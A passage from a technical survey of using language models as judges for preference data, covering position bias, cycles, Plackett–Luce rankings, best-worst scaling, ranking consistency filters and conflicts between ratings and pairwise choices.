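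Sensitivity to order accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. With the three closely matched models, all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a contradiction. There were 67 contradictions among the other 588 instructions. Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17–44% compared with showing the responses in a random order. Allowing ties made the judge's verdicts less stable. When it explained its reasoning first, all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap on 301 instructions without a tie option and 210 with one.

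Strict cycles are uncommon in other studies too, though the rate varies with the task. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8–4.1% of triples formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so a third to a half of the documents still had at least one cycle. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Brocai and Becker, who turned reversed verdicts into ties, found no strict cycles in six small judges. Nearly all the contradictions they found had two ties and a win, which need not be a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

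Chance alone also produces cycles. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks at random from each pair, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that randomness couldn't explain models' inconsistent choices for any model or dataset in the study. But the datasets include moral dilemmas, for which a single scale seems less natural than for response quality.

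A more likely explanation is that the judge's criteria change from one pair to the next. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. Feng and colleagues tested this by having judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect with a checklist, which reduced the number of instructions with contradictions from 68 to 64. These gains are modest, but they suggest that a judge benefits from a fixed standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

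### Comparing every pair

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model, and the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. To remedy this, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into one score per model. The tournament raised the rank correlation with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 with a correction for response length, and from 0.814 to 0.854 without it.

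The fit averages over contradictions instead of resolving them. Given a perfect cycle, it would assign three equal scores, as a reward model would. It works well for ranking models because the judge compares each pair on 805 instructions, so contradictions on individual instructions mostly cancel out. A developer can use the same method to rank several responses to one prompt, but the judge then compares each pair only once or twice, which leaves much less to average, and the number of calls grows quickly. Removing the cycles directly may not be worth the effort. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, and the resulting rankings agreed with human rankings no better overall than a simple count of wins did.

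### What a bare choice leaves out

As the bread example showed, a choice between two responses does not record how much better one is or whether either is good. Sood accepts that comparisons alone are not enough when a response has to meet an absolute standard, such as a safety threshold.

In principle, repeated choices can reveal the size of the quality gap between two responses, because the Bradley–Terry model links it to the win rate. But this works only if the judge's verdicts vary more when the gap is narrower. A judge that returns the same verdict nearly every time, as the models of 2026 do, produces almost the same win rate for narrow and wide gaps.

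Developers can instead ask the judge how strongly it prefers one response, for example on the five-level scale described earlier. The label then includes some information about the size of the difference in quality, which certain training losses can use. But "slightly better" then has to mean the same thing from one pair to the next, and comparison was meant to avoid that problem.

The judge's probability for its verdict could also serve as a measure of strength, but it measures confidence rather than the size of the gap. A judge can be certain that one response is better just because the other has one more typo. The judge may also be overconfident. Solar Decide, one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, gave its verdicts an average probability of 90% but was right 67% of the time. In the tournament of Xu and colleagues, using probabilities instead of plain wins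 raised the rank correlation with human votes only from 0.844 to 0.854, a difference too small to mean much with 20 models.

None of these labels records absolute quality. A developer who needs it can replace the tie option with "both good" and "both bad", or have the judge rate the winner separately and discard the pair if the rating is too low.

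## Ranking many responses at once

Comparing seven responses two at a time takes 21 calls to the judge, or 42 with the order swap. A K-wise ranking gives a verdict on every pair in a single call. Those verdicts can't form a cycle, because a list from best to worst has no room for one. (This doesn't make the judge's criteria any steadier. A judge that would have contradicted itself over three pairs still has to write some order down.)

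### Full rankings and partial ones

The judge can also pick only the best response, or pick the best and the worst and leave the others unordered. Researchers who label text call the second method best-worst scaling.

Picking the best of K responses settles K − 1 pairs, since the winner beats each of the others. Picking the worst also settles K − 1 pairs. Both counts include the pair of best against worst, so the two picks together settle 2(K − 1) − 1 = 2K − 3 pairs.

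| Label | Pairs settled | K = 4 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | K − 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 21 |
| Best and worst | 2K − 3 | 5 of 6 | 11 of 21 |
| Full ranking | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 of 6 | 21 of 21 |

In the bread example, a judge that picks A as best and D as worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C undecided. With seven responses, picking the best and worst leaves ten of the 21 pairs undecided, all of them among the middle five responses.

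Asking for first and second place also settles 2K − 3 pairs, but different ones. A developer who wants to separate good responses from each other can ask for the runner-up, and one who wants a clear contrast can ask for the worst response. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) defines a general version of this label, which ranks only the top m items.

A single best-and-worst pick sorts responses into three levels. To get a finer score, a labeler repeats the task on overlapping groups, usually of four items. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual formula, which subtracts the number of times an item was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, then divides by the number of times it appeared. Scores range from −1 to 1.

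The method has a good record with people. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found the advantage named in its title when people judged how strongly words and phrases express a sentiment. It's less clear whether language models benefit as much. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) raises the possibility that a model rating a single text already compares it implicitly with others. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) built robust rankings by having crowd workers pick the best and worst items over repeated rounds, but concluded that the procedure was too expensive for large-scale labeling.

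### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a whole ranking by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to $e$ raised to its hidden score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

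Here $y_1$ is the response in first place, $y_2$ the one in second place, and so on. The sum in the denominator covers only the responses still available at step $i$. With K = 2 there is one choice to make, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose the four answers about bread have hidden scores of 3 (A), 2 (B), 1 (C) and 0 (D). Raising $e$ to those scores gives 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D comes from three choices:

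| Choice | Still available | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 20.09 / 31.19 = 0.644 |
| B | B, C, D | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665 |
| C | C, D | 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731 |

The product is 0.313. The order A, B, C, D is the most probable of the 24 possible orders, and its reverse has a probability of less than 0.1%. Still, a judge that followed the model would return a different order more than two-thirds of the time, so an exact ranking is an unreliable label even when each response is a full point better than the next.

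*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), a study of search, distinguishes rankers that write out the whole order from rankers that produce a single token. With the second kind, the developer sorts the items by the probability of each one's label at that single position, which takes much less compute. This is the probability that the item comes first. If the Plackett–Luce model holds, sorting by it gives the most probable ranking, so having the ranker also choose second place, third place and so on would not change the result.

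### When the other responses matter

The probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B is $e^{r_A - r_B}$, because the denominators cancel. The odds of A against B therefore don't depend on which other responses are on the list. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and according to *Preselection Bandits* (2019), Plackett–Luce is the only ranking model that satisfies the choice axiom behind it. This assumption allows a response to have one score of its own.

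When a judge reads a list, the other responses can easily affect how it compares any two of them. For example, answer A about bread might mention freezing while answer B doesn't. Adding a fifth answer that explains freezing at length might lead the judge to notice this difference and rank A higher relative to B, although neither had changed. A very bad answer might make a mediocre one look acceptable. In a long list, the judge may also process some responses less thoroughly, depending on what surrounds them.

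*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on UltraFeedback. Two Llama 3 models ranked responses A, B and C, then ranked A, B and a fourth response, D, to show whether replacing C made A and B change places in the ranking. A and B changed places in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion one when they were listed first, compared with 13.5% and 17.0% when C or D was listed first. This may be because the models process text from left to right, so an early response can affect how they process later ones.

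Some of the reversals may be noise, because Tripathi and colleagues report no control in which a judge ranked the same three responses twice. The Plackett–Luce model allows reversals. If a judge puts A above B 60% of the time regardless of the third response, two independent rankings will disagree about A and B 48% of the time. To show a violation of the model, a study has to show that changing the third response changes the odds of A ranking above B.

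Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, did measure the odds, though on a simpler task. They used jev-1.13.0, a typed decision model, to sort short texts into categories, for example messages to a bank by type of request. For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, and measured how the odds between them changed when other labels were added to the list. They repeated the calls to estimate random variation and subtracted it.

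Adding one label typically multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the label, and even a label from an unrelated subject had a measurable effect. Longer lists distorted the odds more. When the lists were padded with unrelated labels, the typical factor was 1.3 for 4 labels, 2.0 for 32 and 2.8 for 255.

Jev is built for this kind of task. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by listing the labels in its prompt and reading its probability for each. Adding one label typically changed the model's odds by a factor of 2 to 3. This setup is closer to how an AI judge reads a list, though a 4-billion-parameter model without chat training is a poor stand-in for a strong judge.

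A judge can violate this assumption without making a mistake. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of being picked as best, and then a third response is added that is B with two words changed. Under Plackett–Luce, each of the three now has a 33% chance. A sensible judge might instead leave A at 50% and split the rest between the two versions of B. This breaks the assumption because the odds of A against B rise from 1:1 to 2:1. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, Jev mostly behaved in this sensible way. The correct label's average probability fell from 66% to 64%, while Plackett–Luce predicted about 49%. This case matters for preference data because near-copies are likely when one model writes all the responses to a prompt.

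When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other labels had almost no effect, but its top answer was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Similarly, an AI judge that rates each response alone gives scores that don't depend on the other responses, but it can't compare responses to notice what one of them lacks.

### How long a list can be

There is little direct evidence on how the quality of a judge's ranking changes with K, the number of chat responses in the list, and developers have mostly set K by judgment. For *HAF-RM* (2024), a study of reward model training, the researchers needed the best two of eight responses and suspected that GPT-3.5 would lose precision if it sorted all eight at once. They had it rank two groups of four, then rank the top two from each group together, which takes three calls instead of one. If the judge is consistent,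 this finds the same top two as a single ranking of all eight, because a response that comes third or lower in its group can't be in the top two overall.

The closest test of list length is again the one by Rajput and colleagues, and its results are somewhat reassuring. Expanding the list from 2 labels to 255 unrelated ones lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 81.4%. When the extra labels came from the same subject, a list of 64 did not lower accuracy. So the odds between two options can change a lot with little effect on the top choice. But a label is only a few words long, while a chat response may be several hundred, so seven responses can make a prompt of thousands of words. The judge also has to keep track of which merits belong to which response.

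Position bias is also harder to control in a list than in a pair. Two responses have only two orders, and swapping them covers both. Four have 24 orders and seven have 5,040, so a developer can only try a few and combine the results. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* notes that this adds a lot of computation. Fine-tuning the ranker on shuffled lists is an alternative, but earlier studies found that it made the rankings worse overall.

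### Nectar

The best-known preference dataset built on K-wise rankings is Nectar, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in late 2023. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 chat prompts with seven responses each, from models that include GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked the seven. Each ranking implies 21 pairs, which gives the 3.8 million comparisons that the developers advertised. (The 21 pairs come from one reading of the responses, so they are worth less than 21 separate verdicts.)

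GPT-4 tended to put the first and second responses in the prompt at the top. To counter this, the developers gave it a random order in which to compare the responses before ranking them. The order of comparison then depends less on the order in the prompt, but GPT-4 still reads the responses in prompt order. It also ranked each set only once, so readers can't tell from the dataset alone which rankings would change if the responses were shuffled again.

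The developers trained a reward model and a chat model, Starling, on these rankings. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) later used Nectar for experiments on question answering and described its responses as human-labeled. But GPT-4 labeled them, so results on Nectar are evidence about learning an AI judge's preferences.

### Ranking the same responses five times

*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) tested how stable such rankings were. The judge was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, but the method still applies.

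Devine followed Nectar's recipe in many languages:

1. The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, with at most 100 per language. After removal of incomplete responses and unreadable rankings, 2,714 prompts in 62 languages remained.
2. Seven models answered each prompt. They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Command R, Command R+, two sizes of Qwen 1.5, and Starling 7B Beta.
3. GPT-4 read all seven responses, wrote a short explanation of each one's merits and drawbacks, and gave a ranking, with ties allowed.
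4. It did this five times per prompt. Only the order of the responses and the dictated order of the explanations changed.

Only 8.4% of the top responses ranked first all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom responses ranked last all five times. Devine set GPT-4's temperature to zero, which makes its output much less random, so the shuffling caused most of the changes in rank.

Five agreements in a row is a strict test, so these figures make GPT-4 look less consistent than it was. If 8.4% is a share of prompts, GPT-4 could have put the same response first in up to about 61% of its rankings, since 0.61 to the fifth power is 0.084. The same calculation for the bottom response gives up to 73%. Picking at random from seven responses would produce five agreements in fewer than 1 prompt in 2,000. GPT-4's rankings contained plenty of information, but a single ranking was an unreliable guide to which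 response was best.

The bottom may have been steadier because serious faults, such as an answer in the wrong language, are easier to agree on than small differences between good answers. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* also found more agreement on the worst item than on the best, though it attributes this to the particular texts. The Plackett–Luce model itself predicts slightly more agreement on last place than on first. In the worked example, D comes last 70% of the time and A comes first 64% of the time, although the scores are evenly spaced.

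### Measuring agreement and combining the rankings

Devine used the five rankings for two purposes, to decide which prompts to keep and to choose a pair of responses from each. Suppose a judge ranked the four answers about bread three times, with these results:

| | First call | Second call | Third call | Sum of ranks | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
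| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The Borda count, a voting method, combines the rankings. With K responses, each ranking gives K points to the response in first place, K − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1. Here A has 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points. Devine labeled the response with the highest count as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and broke ties at random.

Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree. If they agree perfectly, the sums of ranks are as far apart as they can be. If they conflict, the sums bunch around their average. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

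$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2 (K^3 - K)}$$

where $m$ is the number of rankings and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each response's sum of ranks and the average sum. In the table the average is 7.5, so $S$ = 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37 and $W$ = 444/540 = 0.82. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Random rankings don't average 0, however. They average $1/m$, which is 0.2 for five.

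W measures agreement across the whole ranking, but the training pair uses only the top and bottom responses. In the table, W is high even though no response came first every time. The opposite case, a stable pair with a lower W, is more of a problem. With seven responses and five rankings, a judge that always picked the same best and worst responses but ordered the middle five at random would have a W of only about 0.7. A filter might discard that prompt even though its training pair was completely stable. Devine acknowledges that comparing the top and bottom responses directly might be simpler and work better.

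### Training on the consistent prompts

To test the filter, Devine trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter multilingual chat model on prompts with different levels of agreement, and a fifth on a random half. The training method was ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the models out of 10 on translated versions of MT-Bench. As a check without an AI judge, Devine also tested the models on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test.

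| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench, six languages | Belebele, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |
| Random 50% | about 1,350 | 7.47 | not reported |

Training on the most consistent half of the data produced a better chat model than training on all of it, and the most consistent quarter did nearly as well. A random half did worse than either, so the benefit didn't come simply from training on less data.

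The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The consistent half scored 0.20 points higher than the full set, and most of that gain comes from Russian and German. It scored higher in four languages, tied in English and scored slightly lower in French. As the data shrink, the Belebele score goes from 53.5% to 66.2%, then 60.2%, then 66.9%, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of consistency. There was only one run per subset, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on MT-Bench could also be variation between runs. Both judges were also GPT-4 models. One ranked the responses, including its own, which had the highest average Borda count, and the other graded the trained models.

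Even if the gain is real, the consistent prompts may have had more accurate labels, or the filter, like the order swap, may have kept mostly responses that were further apart in quality. Devine expected the filter to work partly for the second reason, because ORPO needs a contrast to learn from. The experiment didn't compare stable and unstable prompts with the same quality gap, so it can't separate the two explanations. A large gap between models was not enough by itself. GPT-4 had the highest average count and GPT-3.5 the lowest, but when Devine always marked GPT-4's response as chosen and GPT-3.5's as rejected, the MT-Bench score was 7.57, below the 7.71 from all the prompts with pairs chosen individually.

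Devine's budget allowed at most five rankings per prompt, and the study doesn't show how many are needed. For future work, Devine suggests the cheaper alternative of ranking each prompt's responses once and keeping the rankings to which the judge assigned the highest probability. This would work only if those rankings also stayed the same when the responses were shuffled, but a judge can assign a high probability to a ranking that depends on the order in which the responses appeared.

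## What happens when the same responses are labeled in two ways

Developers who turn ratings into preference pairs assume that the judge would also choose the higher-rated response in a direct comparison. Several researchers have tested this by collecting both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses.

### Ratings and choices from GPT-3.5

Bansal and colleagues ran a large early test in 2023. They gave about 5,200 instructions to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and collected five responses to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated every response alone from 1 to 7. In separate calls, it chose between the two responses in a pair, with the order swap applied. This gave about 42,000 pairs with both kinds of label. The researchers also collected human labels for 500 pairs. Thirteen people gave ratings and 13 others made choices, and the researchers pooled three people's labels for each item.

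| Outcome | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats tied | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Both named the same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Only the ratings tied | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Only the choices tied | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| The formats named opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and pairwise choices disagreed on 58% of pairs when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 59% when people were. Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. GPT-3.5's ratings tied on 57.4% of pairs and its choices on 47.1%. It was much rarer for the two formats to produce opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response 62% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 66% for people.

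Those figures are still poor, since a coin flip would produce 50%. Equal ratings also hardly predicted ties in GPT-3.5's choices, which tied on 48% of the pairs with equal ratings and 46% of the pairs with different ratings. Overall, the two kinds of label agreed on 42% of pairs, compared with the 38% expected if they had been unrelated but had the same shares of ties and wins.

Some of these results are specific to the judge. The prompt for pairwise choices had no tie option, so every tie was a verdict that changed with the order of the responses. The best judges of 2026 change their verdicts this way much less often. The ratings tied so often because GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6. In a smaller check with GPT-4, the two formats disagreed on 50% of pairs.

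For people, ordinary disagreement could account for much of the conflict. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, they found 62.7% agreement, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and people's choices. So changing the format did about as much damage as changing the person. (The comparison is slightly generous to the formats, because pooling three people's labels on each side should have made them steadier.)

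The written explanations suggest that format matters too. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling", with a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. People who rated the responses checked them against the rules and gave the first scores of 4, 4 and 5 and the second scores of 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second. One found the first boring by comparison, and the other thought the second made more sense.

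Bansal and colleagues also tried a format between the two, in which the annotator saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. On 500 pairs, the order implied by these ratings disagreed with that implied by separate ratings 58% of the time. The labels were numbers in both cases, so seeing the responses together seems to have mattered even though the form of the answer stayed the same. But ties inflate this figure too, and Bansal and colleagues didn't test how often separate ratings would disagree with a second set of separate ratings.

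### The same person in both formats

When different people use each format, disagreement between the people is mixed with disagreement between the formats. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) avoided this by having the same 33 graduate students do both scalar rating and pairwise choice. Two students labeled each of 720 pairs of responses from a dataset released by Anthropic, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between them or declared no preference.

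A student's ratings and choices matched on 60% of pairs and gave opposite winners on only 12%. The other 28% had a tie in just one format. Where both formats gave a winner, they agreed roughly 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the people in the older study. The two studies used different responses, so this isn't a clean comparison, but some of the older study's conflict probably came from using different people for each format.

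When two students used the same format, they agreed on 54% of pairs with ratings and 59% with choices. Each student's own ratings and choices agreed about as often. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats measure related but different things. The study can't establish this, because people change some of their answers even when they repeat the same task, and no student repeated one.

There is better evidence that the two formats differed in which pairs people found hard. The pairs that students strongly disagreed about in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those they strongly disagreed about in the other. A developer who drops "ambiguous" pairs would therefore drop different ones depending on the format. The study also found no sign that choices were more reliable than ratings, though people often prefer choices for that reason.

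### Conflicts in later judges

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with newer judges on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from two chat benchmarks. They also counted a tie in only one format as a conflict. With ratings from 1 to 5, conflicts occurred on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o, 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. These rates are well below the 58% for GPT-3.5, but the data were easier because the researchers balanced the dataset so that every rating was equally common, whereas most of Alpaca's responses were of similar quality.

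However, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in reasoning had conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. This model is a small, early reasoning model, so the result may not apply to the large ones now in use.

To see how many conflicts came from coarse ratings, they extended the scale to 100 points and took the mean of the judge's probabilities. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B but only to 22.6% for GPT-4o, so coarse ratings did not cause most of GPT-4o's conflicts. Tied choices must cause some of the remaining conflicts, since a tie conflicts with even the smallest difference in ratings.

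When a judge rates two responses equally but picks a winner when comparing them, either the ratings missed a real difference or the judge made one up because the prompt asked for a winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* leans toward the second explanation. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each rated pairs of good responses 50 times and compared them 50 times. The average ratings of the two responses were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the judges kept picking winners, and on about a third of the questions they picked the same response every time. But ratings so close to the maximum left little room for a difference to show, and the study had no independent measure of which response was better.

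In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 both score responses from 0 to 100 and compare them directly, using 7,000 pairs that already had reference scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while its direct choices tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference favored one response. GPT-5's choices on these pairs matched the reference 78.5% of the time, with a rate of 66% where the reference scores were close and 94% where they were far apart. In most of these ties, therefore, GPT-5 could detect a difference that its scores did not show. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for quality, but random choices would not have matched them this well.

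### Each format favors models trained on it

The conflict between formats carries over into models trained on the labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest, a method known as best-of-64. People then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

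The reward model trained on choices did better than the one trained on ratings only when people evaluated the responses by choosing between them. In that evaluation, a random Alpaca response beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time, a response picked by the ratings-trained model 39.2%, and one picked by the choice-trained model 45.1%. When people instead rated each response separately, and the higher rating counted as a win, the ratings-trained model's picks improved on a random Alpaca response by 5.0 percentage points and the choice-trained model's by 4.3.

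The two reward models also had different training losses, since one learned to predict a number and the other learned from pairs. As a check, the researchers converted the ratings to pairs so that they could use the same loss for both kinds of data. For this check, they used a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5 judged the results.

| Reward model trained on | Win rate judged by choices | Win rate judged by ratings |
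|---|---|---|
| Choices | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Ratings used directly | 43.9% | 47.7% |

With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so no single gap in the table is convincing on its own. But the same reversal appeared with human evaluators, with GPT-3.5, with both kinds of reward model and, more weakly, after fine-tuning Alpaca on the selected responses.

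Many chat benchmarks rank models by pairwise verdicts, so they may favor models trained on pairwise choices. A convincing comparison of the two sets of labels needs a test that doesn't share a format with either, such as questions with checkable answers.

### Confident, wordy and flattering responses

Tripathi and colleagues tested which format makes a judge easier to mislead. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, recorded which one a judge preferred, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing response. They told o3-mini to make it more assertive, wordier or more ingratiating while keeping its factual content, including any errors. They then asked the judge again. Four open models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, served as judges.

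The rewritten response reversed the judge's original preference in about 35% of cases with pairwise choice and 9% with ratings from 1 to 7. The results were similar for all three styles. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones, and Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice in 38% of cases.

Some of these changes may not have been mistakes, since a more assertive answer may be clearer and a user might reasonably prefer it. The study also reports no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some preferences may have changed just because the wording did. A second experiment avoids the first problem by making tone irrelevant. The judge only had to check whether a response followed three formatting rules, which a program could verify. When both responses followed all the rules, a tie was the right answer. Ratings tied on 85–93% of these pairs, but choices tied on only 2–7%, even though the prompt allowed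 ties.

The researchers then made responses that broke one, two or three of the rules and rewrote them to sound assertive. Without the rewrite, both formats usually identified the response that followed the rules. With it, choices became much less accurate when the bad response broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of ratings hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that the ratings were stable but still sensitive to broken rules.

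In other settings, though, ratings can look robust because the scale is too coarse to register a bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found this in AI judges that assess recorded speech. When the researchers added silence to recordings, one judge gave 84–86% of them the same score as before, but in direct comparisons it picked the padded version only 6.9% of the time. Another judge's scores didn't change when recordings were made louder, but it chose the louder version in 59% of comparisons. Such a bias could appear in the ratings if a developer later switched to a finer scale or averaged the judge's probabilities.

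### Why other studies favor comparisons

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that which format works better for a given judge can depend on the pairs. They used two datasets with human labels. MT-Bench contains ordinary responses from chat models. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

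| Judge | LLMBar, ratings | LLMBar, choices | MT-Bench, ratings | MT-Bench, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Ratings did better than choices in every row for LLMBar and worse in every row for MT-Bench. Jeong and colleagues explain this by analogy with a job interview. An interviewer who sees two candidates together may favor the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills, but seeing them together helps if both speak equally well.

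The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also calculated the ratings differently on the two datasets. On LLMBar they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which nearly eliminates ties. On MT-Bench they used the raw whole numbers, and a tie counted as wrong unless people had also called one. This must explain part of why ratings looked weak on MT-Bench. As described earlier, GPT-4o's ratings came within about 3 points of its joint rankings on MT-Bench when means were used. The human labels in MT-Bench are themselves choices, which could favor a judge that also makes choices.

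The advantage of ratings on LLMBar shrinks as judges improve. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but less than 2 points, or six pairs, for GPT-4o. A judge from 2026 may not have the same weakness to the same degree.

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) adds to the evidence from MT-Bench in favor of comparisons. It tested small open models on summaries, dialogue and other generated text that people had rated, so the format of the human labels didn't favor comparisons. On the coherence of news summaries, FlanT5-3B's scores from 1 to 10 had a rank correlation of 0.15 with human ratings. When the same model compared every pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers ranked the summaries by their share of wins, the correlation was 0.51. For Llama 2 13B, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.41. The gains were similar for most models and tasks.

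Comparing all 16 summaries of an article takes 240 calls, against 16 for scoring them, but the extra calls don't account for most of the comparisons' advantage. With only the two calls for a given pair, FlanT5-3B put the summaries in the right order 68.0% of the time, and using all 240 calls raised this to 70.9%. A more serious limitation is that these models, which have at most 13 billion parameters, could barely score text. ChatGPT's scores for coherence had a correlation of 0.45, close to the best result from comparisons. Using mean scores and more detailed prompts raised Llama 2 13B's correlation to 0.53 on coherence, above its result from comparisons, though its scores still did worse than comparisons on the other three criteria.

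The studies don't really contradict each other, because they measure different things. On ordinary responses, the features that sway a judge in a comparison, such as detail and fluency, tend to go along with quality, and noticing small differences helps. The distractor study and LLMBar use responses designed to break that link. Preference data probably starts out closer to the ordinary case. But training rewards a model for whatever the judge favors, so if the judge favors a confident tone, later responses will contain more of it, and the pairs may come to resemble the adversarial ones. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, the models climbed considerably in a ranking based on choices and much less in one based on ratings.

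A judge can also assess each response alone before choosing between them. Jeong and colleagues had judges analyze each response without seeing the other, then choose with both analyses in the prompt. On LLMBar, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini. When the judges wrote separate analyses but could see both responses throughout, accuracy reached only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from hiding the competing response. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study, got only one more LLMBar pair right with the method. On MT-Bench, the method made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about 3 points each. It also needs an extra call for each response, although a developer can reuse the analysis in later comparisons.

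## How much information each kind of label carries, and at what cost

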